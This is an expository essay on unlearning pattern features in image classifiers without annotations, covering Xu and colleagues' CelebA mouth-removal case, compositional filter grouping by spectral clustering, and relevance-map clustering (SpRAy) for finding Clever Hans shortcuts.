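# Finding and unlearning pattern features without annotations

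## What the task is and when it arises

Machine unlearning removes the influence of certain data from a trained model. Usually that data is a set of training examples. If a user withdraws her photographs, for instance, the model's owner has to undo what the model learned from them. Feature unlearning keeps the examples in the training set and removes only the influence of one recurring feature in them, such as the mouth in a collection of faces, so that the model behaves as if it had never learned from mouths. The task is hardest when nobody recorded which images contain the feature or where it appears in them, because the owner then has to find the feature before removing it.

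Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Too Much*, studied such a case using a classifier that decides whether the person in a photograph is bald. The photographs come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the class labels give only "bald" or "not bald". The task was to remove any influence the mouth had on the classifier's decisions.

An image classifier is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the class labels. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that already works, often on altered data. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, each layer has a set of filters. A filter passes over the image and produces a number, called an activation, at every position.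 The activation is high where the filter meets the kind of local pattern it responds to. The grid of activations for one image is the filter's feature map. Early filters mostly respond to simple textures and late ones to parts of objects, so a late filter may respond to mouths even though no label mentioned them.

The work has five stages.

1. Discover the pattern. Xu and colleagues trained a second network, the identifier model, on the CelebA portraits, with an extra term in the loss that pushes groups of its filters to respond to different patterns. From these filters they picked one that responded to the mouth.
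2. Test the discovery. A filter that responds to mouths in the few images someone looks at may also respond to chins or beards. The feature maps that Xu and colleagues show as evidence of clean separation come from another experiment, with photographs of birds, and they report no separate test for the mouth filter.
3. Mark the instances. They ran each portrait through the identifier model, enlarged the mouth filter's feature map to the size of the portrait, and deleted every pixel at which the map was not zero.
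4. Fine-tune. They went on training the bald classifier on the portraits with the holes in them, keeping the old class labels.
5. Check. Accuracy on baldness hardly moved. A classifier for smiling went through the same treatment, and its accuracy fell substantially, as one would expect of a classifier that needs the mouth. Gradient maps, which show the pixels to which a network's output is most sensitive, no longer showed the mouth.

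The steady accuracy on baldness is limited evidence, since a baldness classifier that had never used the mouth would have given the same result. The case also only simulates missing annotations, because CelebA has a label for whether the mouth is slightly open, but the procedure never takes it as input.

### Instances, classes and features

Unlearning requests vary in scope. Let $D$ be the training set, $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure and $M = \mathcal{A}(D)$ the trained model. In instance unlearning, the request is to unlearn a subset $D_u$ of $D$, and a procedure $\mathcal{U}(M, D, D_u)$ must return a model $M_u$ that performs as if it had never been trained on $D_u$. Class unlearning is the special case in which $D_u$ contains every instance of one class, such as all images of the digit three.

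Both can be judged by comparing the result with a model retrained from scratch on the remaining data, $D \setminus D_u$. *Towards Efficient Machine Unlearning Based on Explainable Techniques* (Xu, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the 2024 work as a chapter, grades procedures by how closely they match retraining. Exact unlearning yields the same distribution of models as retraining. Strong unlearning yields a distribution of parameters close to that of retraining. Weak unlearning matches retraining only in the final activations and guarantees nothing about the internal parameters.

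To define feature unlearning, Xu and colleagues write each training instance as a triple $(\mathbf{x}_i, y_i, \mathbf{f}_i)$ of an image, its class label, and a list of annotations such as "pointy nose: true". A feature unlearning procedure $\mathcal{U}_f(M, D, f)$ takes the trained model $M$, the training set $D$ and one feature $f$. It returns a model $M_u$ that performs as though $f$ had never appeared in the training set.

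This definition identifies the feature by its annotation, but in the annotation-free case there is none. The algorithm instead takes as input an index that points to one output of the identifier model, so "the mouth" means, in practice, whatever that output responds to.

The other open question is how to judge the result, because nobody has a set of otherwise identical portraits without mouths on which to retrain a model for comparison. Tabular data avoids this problem because a feature is a column, which can be removed. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, proved that for models that process their input through a linear transformation, training with a column set to zero gives the same model as training without it. *Unlearning to Protect* (2026), on the security of networked devices, sets to zero every first-layer weight attached to the unwanted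 column. In portraits, the mouth occupies different pixels in each picture, so somebody has to decide which pixels count as mouth and what to put in their place before "never seen a mouth" has a definite meaning.

Matching a retrained model's outputs may not be enough, even when one is available for comparison. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, proved that an unlearned and a retrained model can agree on every output but disagree after a single training step on their last layers, if their internal features differ. They also constructed a case in which deleting an arbitrarily small share of the data causes the retrained model to drop a shortcut and learn a feature that the original model never had. They studied deleting instances, but the point probably also applies to unlearning features. A network that can no longer use the mouth may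 have to rely on something else, which the unlearning request does not specify.

Unlearning a feature can also mean removing something from a model's output. In *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* (2025), it means that an image generator stops producing cars, or the style of Van Gogh. The bald classifier, by contrast, still chooses between the same two answers and only has to ignore part of its input.

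### Patterns and attributes

Xu and colleagues sort features into two types, building on an older list of six kinds of feature that convolutional networks represent. Pattern features, such as a nose, a wing or the state of a mouth, are objects or parts of objects with a shape and a location. Attribute features are scenes, textures, materials and colours, which lack distinct contours. In portraits, being male and being young also count as attributes. The type depends on how a feature appears in the image, so a blue patch beside a skin lesion is a pattern because one could cut around it, while a bluish cast over the whole photograph is an attribute.

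According to the paper, the annotation-free method handles only patterns. The identifier model's late filters respond to features at a particular location in the image, and the marking step deletes the pixels there. Youth has no single location because it shows in the skin, hair and jawline at once, and a mask covering all of these would leave little of the face.

The restriction excludes the examples Xu and colleagues use to explain why feature unlearning matters, which are age, gender and skin colour. It also excludes their example of a feature without annotations, skin colour in a gender classifier. By their own division these are all attributes, which the annotation-free method cannot unlearn.

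### What "without annotations" leaves out

For features that do have annotations, Xu and colleagues use an adversarial method instead. A remover network masks each image, and an adversary network tries to predict the annotated feature from the masked image. The remover learns to hide the feature from the adversary while still letting the classifier do its task. Training alternates between these two networks and fine-tuning the classifier on the masked images. The method can handle attributes as well as patterns, but the adversary needs labels for the feature to train.

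Doing without annotations therefore saves work, but the phrase "without annotations" can mean three different things. One is that no labels exist for the feature. Xu and colleagues use the phrase this way, and their second method does work without such labels. So does the discovery step in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020). For each of a classifier's predictions, it computes a relevance map, which is a heatmap of how much each part of the image contributed. It then analyses the maps in bulk to find strategies that nobody intended.

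Despite the phrase "without annotations", the procedure still needs class labels, so it cannot be run on a set of unsorted images. The identifier model trains partly on the ordinary classification loss, and the fine-tuning step uses the class label of every image. The correction step of Anders and colleagues also needs class labels in the version that continues training.

Both methods still need human judgement. A person chose the mouth filter and decided that the mouth was the feature to remove. Anders and colleagues call their discovery step semi-automated, and note that whether a characteristic of the data is an artefact or a legitimate sign often depends on what people expect of the model and on expert knowledge of the field. Both methods save the labour of labelling a feature in thousands of images, but someone has to examine the results of the analysis and interpret them correctly.

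### Reasons for wanting it

The oldest motive for unlearning is privacy. Warnecke and colleagues cite the European data protection regulation, which lets people ask a service to remove their personal information, and models that memorise card numbers or repeat abusive text. Such material is often spread across many instances. A celebrity's leaked address may appear in thousands of posts, and deleting them all removes far more than the address. Having to change so many instances also defeats a standard shortcut for instance unlearning, which splits the training data into parts, trains a sub-model on each, and retrains only the sub-models whose part has changed. Warnecke and colleagues calculate that with 20 parts, changes to as few as 150 data points are enough to affect all of them. Retraining the whole model may be too expensive, or impossible if the owner was not allowed to keep the data.

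A privacy request, however, usually describes what must be removed. Warnecke and colleagues' method assumes such a description is available. They list the need to know the data in advance as one of its limitations and leave detection to others.

Another reason to unlearn a feature is to reduce bias. If a feature correlates with a class only because of how the dataset was assembled, removing it may make the classifier fairer without any rebalancing of the data. Xu and colleagues tested this on portraits selected to create a bias. In one set of 36,000, used to train a classifier for slightly open mouths, 32,000 showed either a man or an open mouth but not both, so sex strongly predicted the label. Two standard measures of unequal treatment between groups fell gradually during unlearning, with little change in the classifier's performance. They did not fall when the same classifier was trained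 further on the same data. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the adversarial method with annotations and is only weak evidence that the annotation-free method would do as well.

Spurious correlations are the strongest reason to search for features without annotations. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the class label that holds in the training data but not in the task itself. Anders and colleagues call a classifier that depends on one a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a Berlin horse that seemed to do sums but was reading the examiner's body language. They distinguish these artefacts from backdoors, which are trigger patterns that an attacker plants in the training data. Backdoors override the valid features in an image, whereas Clever Hans artefacts occur naturally, nearly always alongside valid signs of the class, and are harder to detect because their influence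 is weaker. Nobody will have annotated an artefact they don't know about, and searching millions of images by eye is impractical.

### How the procedure came about

One of the two lines of research that led to this task is work on explaining what classifiers do. In 2020, Anders and colleagues reviewed several earlier attempts under the heading "feature unlearning". In some of these, a person replaces the offending region of an image with noise. Others add a penalty to the loss whenever the network's relevance maps highlight the wrong part of the image. Anders and colleagues doubted that the penalties can guarantee a correction, because other researchers had shown that one can manipulate a model to produce arbitrary relevance maps without changing its predictions.

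Their own workflow uses relevance maps to find artefacts, represents each as a direction in the network's activations, and offers two corrections. One suppresses the direction with almost no further training. The other adds the artefact to images of all classes and continues training, so that the artefact no longer distinguishes any class. This second correction is close to the reverse of cutting out mouths, because it keeps the pattern in the images.

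The other line comes from privacy research. Warnecke and colleagues presented what they describe as the first method for unlearning features and labels, based on influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how a fitted model would change if one altered some of its data. Take the affected instances $Z$ and their corrected versions $\tilde{Z}$, in which the feature has a neutral value or zero. The simpler of their two updates adds to the trained parameters $\theta^*$ the quantity

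$$\Delta = \tau \, \big( G(Z) - G(\tilde{Z}) \big),$$

where $G(S)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, computed at $\theta^*$ and added up over the instances in a set $S$, and $\tau$ is a small step size. In words, the parameters move to fit the corrected data and away from the original data, in one step. On a small language model that had memorised a planted telephone number, this was about a thousand times faster than retraining.

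The formal guarantee covers only models with a strongly convex loss, such as logistic regression, which excludes deep networks. The image experiment dealt with wrong class labels rather than anything visible in the pictures.

Xu and colleagues extended the privacy-motivated work to images and added the step that Warnecke and colleagues had left out, finding the feature. Research on Clever Hans predictors had pursued much the same aim for years, so their claim that no relevant research on feature unlearning existed for image classifiers is true at most of work described as machine unlearning. A later method, from Yang, Li and Wang's *Feature Unlearning*, randomly shuffles the unwanted feature among the training instances, such as noses among CelebA portraits, and then fine-tunes with the original loss. It has theoretical guarantees, but someone still has to specify the feature.

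## Training a network so that its filters separate patterns

Xu and colleagues needed a filter that responds to mouths and little else to cut mouths out of portraits. Ordinary classifiers rarely have such a filter, because a filter can help lower the classification loss while responding to several unrelated things. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) gives the example of a filter in a late layer that is active on both the head and the legs of a cat.

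Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how badly ordinary filters mix patterns. They used images with segmentation masks, which assign every pixel to a named part or to the background. For each filter they took the region of each test image where its activation exceeds a threshold. They then computed the share $P_j$ of that region, across all images, that lies on part $j$. The filter's inconsistency is the entropy of these shares:

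$$H = -\sum_j P_j \log P_j.$$

A filter's inconsistency is 0 if its region always lies on heads, and $\log 2$, or about 0.69, if the region lies half on heads and half on torsos. The value rises as the region spreads over more parts. For a baseline with no consistency, Shen and colleagues shuffled an ordinary network's feature maps among the images, so that they compared the region from one photograph with the masks of another. The same network's unshuffled filters scored close to this baseline.

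That finding depends partly on counting weak activations as well as strong ones. In *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) kept only the strongest 0.5% of each filter's activations and counted a match when the filter's region and a named part shared more than a fifth of their combined area. The average filter in an ordinary VGG-16, a convolutional network common in this research, matched its best part in about half of the images that contained that part. An ordinary filter may therefore respond most strongly to one recognisable part and more weakly to many other things. The weak responses matter for unlearning because the marking step deletes pixels wherever the feature map is not zero.

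### One filter for one part

Zhang and colleagues dealt with the mixing by adding a second term to the training loss. For each filter in a late layer, the term is the negative of the mutual information between the filter's feature maps and the location of a part. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is high when the part's location nearly determines the feature map.

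The training images have no annotations showing where the part is, so the method uses templates. For a feature map of $n \times n$ positions there are $n^2$ templates, each with a peak at one position and negative values far away from it. One more template is negative everywhere and represents images without the part. The loss pushes every feature map to fit exactly one template. A filter trained this way tends to be active at a single spot in images of one class and inactive on other classes. On photographs of six kinds of animal, the average rate at which VGG-16's filters matched a part rose from 0.495 to 0.770.

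The templates suit parts that cover a roughly round area, which limits what the method can find. Zhang and colleagues also assume that each image contains one object and that a shape repeated across it is texture, which would exclude several coloured patches around one skin lesion. Most of the trained filters responded to the animals' heads, the most distinctive part, rather than the rest of the body. Finding a pattern that nobody suspects requires wider coverage.

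### Groups of filters

Shen and colleagues' compositional network has no templates. Its loss encourages each filter to be active in the same places as the other filters in its group and in different places from filters outside the group. They grouped the filters because earlier research had found that networks usually represent a part with several filters.

Let $\Omega$ be the set of all filters in the chosen layer, divided into groups $A_1, \dots, A_K$ with no overlap. The similarity of filters $i$ and $j$ is

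$$s_{ij} = \rho_{ij} + 1,$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the Pearson correlation between their feature maps over the training images. To compute it, one subtracts from each feature map the filter's average map, multiplies the two filters' deviations position by position, adds up the products over all images, and scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. Adding one keeps the similarity from being negative, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Two filters score near 2 if their activations rise and fall at the same positions in the same images.

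For each group $A_k$, let $W_k$ be the sum of the similarities $s_{ij}$ with both filters in the group. Let $T_k$ be the sum with the first filter in the group and the second anywhere in the layer. The grouping loss is

$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{W_k}{T_k}.$$

The loss is low when most of the similarity involving a group's filters is between filters within that group. Shen and colleagues add this loss to the classification loss with a weight of 1 for most networks and 0.1 for VGG-16, which they considered the hardest to optimise. For classifiers with more than two classes, they add another term that makes each group respond mainly to a few classes.

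This loss does not refer to parts of objects, so a group that covers the mouth and chin together can satisfy it just as well as one that covers only the mouth. Some groups in the trained networks respond to regions without a fixed shape, such as the sky behind a bird.

Training has to find both the parameters and the grouping, so Shen and colleagues alternate between them. With the grouping fixed, ordinary training changes the filters. With the filters fixed, choosing the grouping becomes a standard problem. Each fraction in the loss equals one minus the share of the group's similarity that goes to filters outside it. That outside similarity is $T_k - W_k$, so

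$$\text{Loss} + K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{T_k - W_k}{T_k}.$$

If the filters are seen as points joined by links of strength $s_{ij}$, the right-hand side measures how much link strength the grouping cuts, relative to each group's total. Apart from a constant factor, this is the normalised cut, which researchers had long used to divide images into regions.

No fast method is known for finding the best normalised cut in large cases. Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem, in which a filter can belong partly to several groups, and then assigns each filter to a single group. It needs only standard linear algebra, but *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) stresses that nothing guarantees the quality of the final groups. Shen and colleagues repeat the clustering after every pass through the training data, so the groups follow the filters as they change.

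### An example with four filters

Suppose that filters 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, as do filters 3 and 4, and that every other pair has a correlation of −0.5. Adding one gives the similarities

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1.9 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 1.9 & 2 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 2 & 1.9 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 1.9 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row adds up to 4.9. For the group {1, 2}, the similarities within the group add up to 7.8 and the similarities to all filters add up to 9.8. The group {3, 4} has the same sums, so the loss is $-2 \times 7.8/9.8$, or about −1.59. If the groups are {1, 3} and {2, 4} instead, the similarities within each add up to 5, and the loss is about −1.02.

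Spectral clustering uses the normalised Laplacian matrix, $L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $S$. In this example, $L$ is $I - S/4.9$. Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.41, 0.98 and 0.98. The eigenvector for 0.41 has one sign on filters 1 and 2 and the opposite sign on filters 3 and 4, so it recovers the right grouping.

The eigenvalues also suggest how many groups there are. If a layer consisted of $K$ groups with no similarity between them, exactly $K$ eigenvalues would be zero. When the groups are well but not completely separated, the first $K$ eigenvalues are small and the next is clearly larger. The eigengap heuristic therefore sets $K$ to the number of eigenvalues before the largest jump. The jumps here are 0.41, 0.57 and 0, and the largest comes after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two groups.

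The loss alone is not enough to choose the number of groups. One group holding all four filters gives a loss of −1 and the two correct pairs give −1.59, but four groups of one filter each give −1.63, so choosing the number with the lowest loss would split the pairs.

### How well the grouping works

Shen and colleagues tested the method on six network designs and four image datasets: birds from CUB200-2011, faces from CelebA and Helen, and animals from PASCAL-Part. They applied the grouping loss to a late layer because a middle layer gave textures and local shapes instead of parts.

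The threshold for counting an activation affects the inconsistency score, so they compared networks at equal levels of a second measure, diversity, which is the share of an image's pixels that lie in the regions of at least a fifth of the filters. At the same diversity, the compositional networks were more consistent than both ordinary networks and those trained with Zhang and colleagues' loss.

Diversity measures how much of the image the filters cover, not how many distinct patterns they detect, despite its name. It would be at its maximum if every filter were active over the whole image. If a layer instead had 16 equal groups of filters whose regions never overlapped, any pixel would lie in the regions of at most a sixteenth of the filters. This is below the required fifth, so the layer would have a diversity of zero even though its groups were perfectly separated.

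The masks also limit what the inconsistency scores can show. Shen and colleagues used five categories for birds (head, torso, legs, tail and background) and three for faces (face, hair and background). They merged the lips, nose, eyes and skin into "face", so a filter that responds only to mouths would score as perfectly consistent, and so would one that responds to mouths, noses and eyebrows. The result supports the claim that grouped filters separate large parts, but it doesn't show whether any filter can isolate a mouth, which the baldness case required.

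The grouping reduced accuracy only slightly. The table gives Shen and colleagues' figures in per cent, with the ordinary network first and the compositional network second. The first three columns of results are for separating one category from other images, and the last is for distinguishing six kinds of animal.

| Network | PASCAL-Part, one animal | CUB200-2011 | CelebA | PASCAL-Part, six animals |
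|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 97.07 / 96.29 | 99.76 / 99.41 | – | 87.51 / 86.37 |
| VGG-16 | 98.66 / 97.12 | 99.86 / 99.27 | 90.47 / 90.70 | 89.71 / 87.51 |
| ResNet-18 | 97.77 / 96.90 | 99.81 / 98.49 | 89.60 / 89.76 | – |
| ResNet-50 | 97.88 / 97.30 | 99.88 / 99.27 | 90.21 / 89.63 | – |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.29 / 97.52 | 99.92 / 98.83 | – | 91.28 / 91.75 |
| DenseNet-161 | 98.70 / 98.14 | 99.96 / 99.61 | – | 93.48 / 92.66 |

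The compositional network was less accurate in 16 of the 19 comparisons, by at most 2.2 percentage points. On the Helen faces, both kinds of network scored between 99.85% and 100%. These losses hardly matter for unlearning if the compositional network is used only to find patterns and another network does the classification.

Two designs in the table, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, are residual networks, which have skip connections that carry activations past some layers. Zhang and colleagues had left such networks out of their tests because skip connections mix the patterns of different filters in one feature map. Xu and colleagues' identifier model is also a residual network, so it matters to them that the grouping loss works on this design.

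Shen and colleagues also show some filters that did not represent anything meaningful. They say there were very few but give no count. They limited their multi-class test to six kinds of animal because a layer has a fixed number of filters. With more classes, each class gets fewer filters, which they say makes the filters harder to interpret.

### Choosing the number of groups

Shen and colleagues set the number of groups in advance. They used 5 for the bird photographs, the Helen faces and the networks that recognise a single kind of animal, and 16 for the six-animal task. They also used 16 for CelebA, because networks trained on those portraits usually learned finer details. On CelebA, 16 groups showed more patterns than 8.

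Xu and colleagues wanted a rule that would find as many patterns as possible, since an owner may be asked to unlearn any of them. They compute the eigenvalues of the Laplacian and take the five largest gaps. Each gap gives a candidate number of groups, and they use the highest. *An Automated Spectral Clustering for Multi-scale Data* (2019) describes the usual rule, which takes the single largest gap and works mainly when the clusters are well separated.

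There is a good reason to depart from the usual rule here, although Xu and colleagues do not give it. Because the similarity adds one to the correlation, two uncorrelated filters have a similarity of 1, half the maximum. For example, in a layer of 512 filters in 16 groups of 32, with a correlation of 0.9 within groups and 0 between them, the first eigenvalue is 0, the next fifteen are 0.947, and the rest are almost exactly 1. The largest gap by far comes after the first eigenvalue, so the usual rule would put all 512 filters in one group. The four-filter example avoids this problem because its two groups are negatively correlated, but sixteen groups cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with one another.

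The second-largest gap in the larger layer, 0.053, follows the sixteenth eigenvalue. Xu and colleagues' rule selects this gap if none of the other three gaps in the top five comes later. All the other gaps are nearly zero in this idealised layer, and in a real layer their ranking by size would depend on small irregularities in the correlations. A single late gap among the five would make the number of groups far too high. The four-filter example has only three gaps, so all of them are in the top five and the rule gives three groups, which splits a pair that belongs together.

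The timing of the eigenvalue calculation is a bigger problem. The algorithm that Xu and colleagues print creates the identifier model, computes the eigenvalues, fixes the number of groups, divides the filters among them, and then starts training. The eigenvalues therefore describe a layer that the grouping loss has not yet changed. The layer may not have learned anything, since the first stage of training is meant to give the model what the paper calls "a basic level of classification performance".

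There is little reason to expect the filters to form clear clusters before training. In the experiments in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, the gap between eigenvalues is obvious for four well-separated clusters, harder to see when the clusters blur, and absent when they overlap heavily. A number of groups computed from an untrained layer is therefore better treated as a setting, like Shen and colleagues' 5 or 16, than as a count of the patterns in the images. The grouping loss then pushes the filters into that many groups, whether or not the images contain that many separate patterns.

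The initial division of the filters may also become outdated. The algorithm has no step for regrouping them, although Xu and colleagues say their remaining settings follow those of Shen and colleagues, which may include one. Without regrouping, the filters would change throughout the first stage of training while the groups stayed the same. Choosing the number of groups and dividing the filters after the first stage would avoid both problems with little extra work.

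### The identifier model in practice

Xu and colleagues trained the identifier model for CelebA in two stages. The first used only the classification loss, for 200 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.000001. The second added the grouping loss, for 2,500 passes at 0.00001. Because both stages use the classification loss, the layer should keep patterns that help with the identifier's own classification task. Xu and colleagues do not say which of CelebA's labels the identifier learned to predict.

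This means that discovery takes a lot of computation. In their experiments with annotations, Xu and colleagues trained the baldness classifier itself for ten passes. Training the identifier for 2,700 passes undermines one of the main attractions of unlearning, which is avoiding the computation needed to retrain. The extra computation is easier to justify if the owner expects many requests, because one identifier works for every pattern that it separates.

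To test their rule for the number of groups, Xu and colleagues trained two networks on the bird photographs in PASCAL-Part. One used their rule, and the other followed Shen and colleagues' method with a fixed 16 groups. They displayed feature maps from both networks and interpreted them as showing that the rule led to more kinds of pattern and used every filter, while some filters in the 16-group network did not help identify anything.

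The comparison uses only these pictures. Xu and colleagues give no inconsistency or diversity scores, although Shen and colleagues had already computed both for birds from the same collection. Shen and colleagues have also released their code, trained models and datasets, which would have made a numerical comparison easier. Xu's 2025 thesis still presents the comparison as a figure, and the chapter's only two tables are about the bias experiments.

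The choice of 16 groups also makes the comparison less fair. Xu and colleagues say that the number of groups in the earlier method is random, but Shen and colleagues chose it for each dataset and used 5 for networks that recognise a single animal such as a bird. Idle filters might be a result of using 16 groups where 5 would be enough. Xu and colleagues do not report how many groups their own rule produced, so it is unclear whether the results differ because of the rule or just because the number of groups changed. Training the same network with several fixed numbers of groups and scoring each one would settle this.

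### Patterns in a different network

Even a perfect identifier model would show only the patterns that the identifier represents, because its training does not involve the baldness classifier. When Xu and colleagues picked out a mouth filter in the identifier, they still did not know whether the baldness classifier used mouths.

How much this matters depends on the reason for unlearning. If an owner has to remove the influence of mouths, whatever that influence is, a reliable mouth detector is enough, and it can come from any network. If the owner wants to find a spurious correlation, they need to know what the classifier relies on. Zhang and colleagues mention a network that recognised lipstick partly from features of the eyes. An identifier trained on the same portraits might have a clear group for eyes, but it would probably also have groups for noses and hair, and nothing would show that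 the eyes were the shortcut.

The identifier can also miss a pattern that the classifier uses. For example, a small coloured patch that appears in a few images may not get its own group, particularly if the number of groups is too low. Training the identifier on the same images and class labels as the classifier makes the two networks more likely to learn the same shortcuts, since those shortcuts help both predict the labels, but it does not guarantee this.

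One could apply the grouping loss to the classifier itself, so that the groups would at least belong to the right model. Shen and colleagues did something close to this when they initialised each compositional network with the parameters of a trained ordinary network. But the extra training reorganises the filters that the owner wants to examine. A shortcut may have changed or disappeared in the retrained network by the time the groups are clear enough to interpret, even though the original classifier, which is already in use, still relies on it.

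## Finding patterns in a network that is left unchanged

To learn what a classifier relies on, its owner can analyse what it computes for the training images without changing its parameters. Some researchers group the images by which parts mattered to the predictions. Others look for images with unusual activations, or split the activations into many candidate features for a person to examine.

### Clustering relevance maps

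Anders and colleagues computed their relevance maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the network's output for a class among the pixels of the image. If $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the output for image $\mathbf{x}$ and $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$, the relevances have to add up to the output:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(\mathbf{x}).$$

LRP starts at the output and works back through the network one layer at a time. Suppose that unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, and that unit $i$ in the layer before it contributed $z_{ij}$ to its activation. This contribution is typically the activation of unit $i$ times the weight of the connection. Unit $i$ then receives

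$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j.$$

The rule splits each unit's relevance among the units that contributed to it, in proportion to their contributions. If two units contributed 2 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 6, they receive 4 and 2.

The results become erratic when contributions nearly cancel. For example, if two units contribute 3 and −2 and the relevance to divide between them is 1, they receive 3 and −2. In the middle layers, Anders and colleagues therefore used a variant that gives extra weight to positive contributions. If it counts them double, the units receive 1.5 and −0.5.

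An LRP map shows how much each pixel contributed to the output the network gave, whereas a gradient map shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

Each map explains only one prediction, and thousands of maps are too many to compare by eye. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which automates the comparison for one class at a time.

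1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class. This takes one pass forward through the network and one back.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size and shape.
3. Measure how similar the maps are to one another, and group them by spectral clustering, the same technique that groups filters in a compositional network.
4. Use the gaps between successive eigenvalues to pick out well-separated clusters.
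5. Show the images and maps of each cluster to a person, who decides what the classifier was relying on.

SpRAy clusters the maps rather than the photographs, so two pictures that look different can fall in the same cluster if the classifier relied on the same corner of both. The computation is moderate for one class, although a class of 1,000 images already has 499,500 pairs of maps.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the method on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs in 20 categories. They began with a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older design than deep networks. Its maps for horse photographs formed four clusters. The maps in one cluster highlighted the horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The maps in the other two highlighted a source tag that appears in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs.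 Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the prediction "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse.

The tag had almost no effect on a deep network fine-tuned on the same collection, but this network had its own shortcut. It accepts only square images, so software pads the edges of other photographs. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise them. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected the network's maps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing this. SpRAy revealed it, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. A separate identifier model could easily have missed that the two classifiers had learned different shortcuts from the same kind of photographs.

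### From twenty classes to a thousand

Anders and colleagues analysed ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and would therefore give 32,000 clusters to inspect at 32 per class. They added a score that ranks the classes by how well their clusters separate. It compares the distance between the clusters' averages with the spread inside each cluster, and takes the mean over several ways of dividing the class. A high score suggests that the classifier uses clearly different strategies for different images of the class.

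They first tested the score on handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they made a dataset in which a fifth of that digit's images were coloured, and trained a network on it. They then coloured every image in a validation set to see how much the colour misled the network. Six digits had a high score, and for five of these the network's accuracy on the coloured images fell below 30%. The sixth was the digit 1, where the colour caused comparatively little confusion. The score was close to zero for the digit 8, even though that network had learned the shortcut and often mistook coloured digits for an 8.

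On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues checked the ranking against their judgement of which classes contained artefacts. The ranking agreed well with their judgement among the 20 classes with the highest scores, but was little better than chance among the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random. Some of the lowest-scoring classes also contained artefacts. The score can help users decide which classes to inspect first, but a low score is no evidence that a class is free of artefacts.

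The clusters revealed a variety of artefacts. Some photographs of garbage trucks share a watermark, and the class "carton" has one watermark in Chinese characters and another in Latin letters. Many pictures of stoles show them on mannequins, and the classifier, a VGG-16 network, relied partly on the mannequins' heads. One cluster in the class "laptop" consists of digital renderings of the same computer from the same angle, with different patterns on its lid.

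The class "swimming trunks" was harder to interpret. Anders and colleagues divided it into 32 clusters and measured how much each contributed to the score by recomputing the score without it. The two clusters that contributed most contained valid pictures of swimming trunks that happened to look alike. The artefact, men's bare upper bodies, came third. A program that unlearned the most separate cluster would have removed legitimate evidence and kept the shortcut. Separability measures how unusual a strategy is, so a person who knew what swimming trunks are had to decide whether it was legitimate.

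### Patterns that move around

The source tag on the horse photographs formed two clusters, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones, presumably because the tag lands in a different place when the maps are shrunk to a common shape. Input maps record position, so SpRAy works best on patterns that always appear in the same part of the picture.

LRP also assigns relevance to the units inside the network as it works back to the pixels, and one can cluster these values instead. Anders and colleagues found that the clusters for the laptops, and for a grey border around pictures of mountain bikes, separated most clearly at the input. The clusters for swimming trunks separated best at an intermediate layer. This suggests that simple marks are easiest to find in the pixels and more complex patterns deeper in the network, although three classes are limited evidence.

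A test on medical images supports the same conclusion. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 network on photographs of skin lesions, some of which include a ruler beside the lesion. They clustered only the melanoma images, so that the clusters would reflect different reasons for the same diagnosis. In the input maps, images framed by the black circle of a microscope formed a cluster, but those with rulers were scattered among the others. Pahde and colleagues then clustered the relevances from a late layer instead, keeping each filter's highest value but not its position in the image. The rulers now formed a cluster too, because they could be grouped even when they lay in different places.

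They also clustered the filters by how relevant each was across the images, which revealed filters for rulers and for a bluish tint. But when they artificially brightened some chest X-rays, the brightness was hard to see among the filters and easy to find by clustering the images. Each artefact they studied showed up in at least one kind of analysis. They could tell which analysis had worked because they had inserted some of the artefacts themselves and knew of others from earlier research. Someone without that knowledge would have to try several kinds of analysis.

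Another weakness of clustering is that it needs contrast within the class. If every horse photograph had the tag in the same corner, every map would highlight it and no separate cluster would form. The average map of the class would then be more informative. If only a handful of images lack the shortcut, they may be too few to form a cluster of their own.

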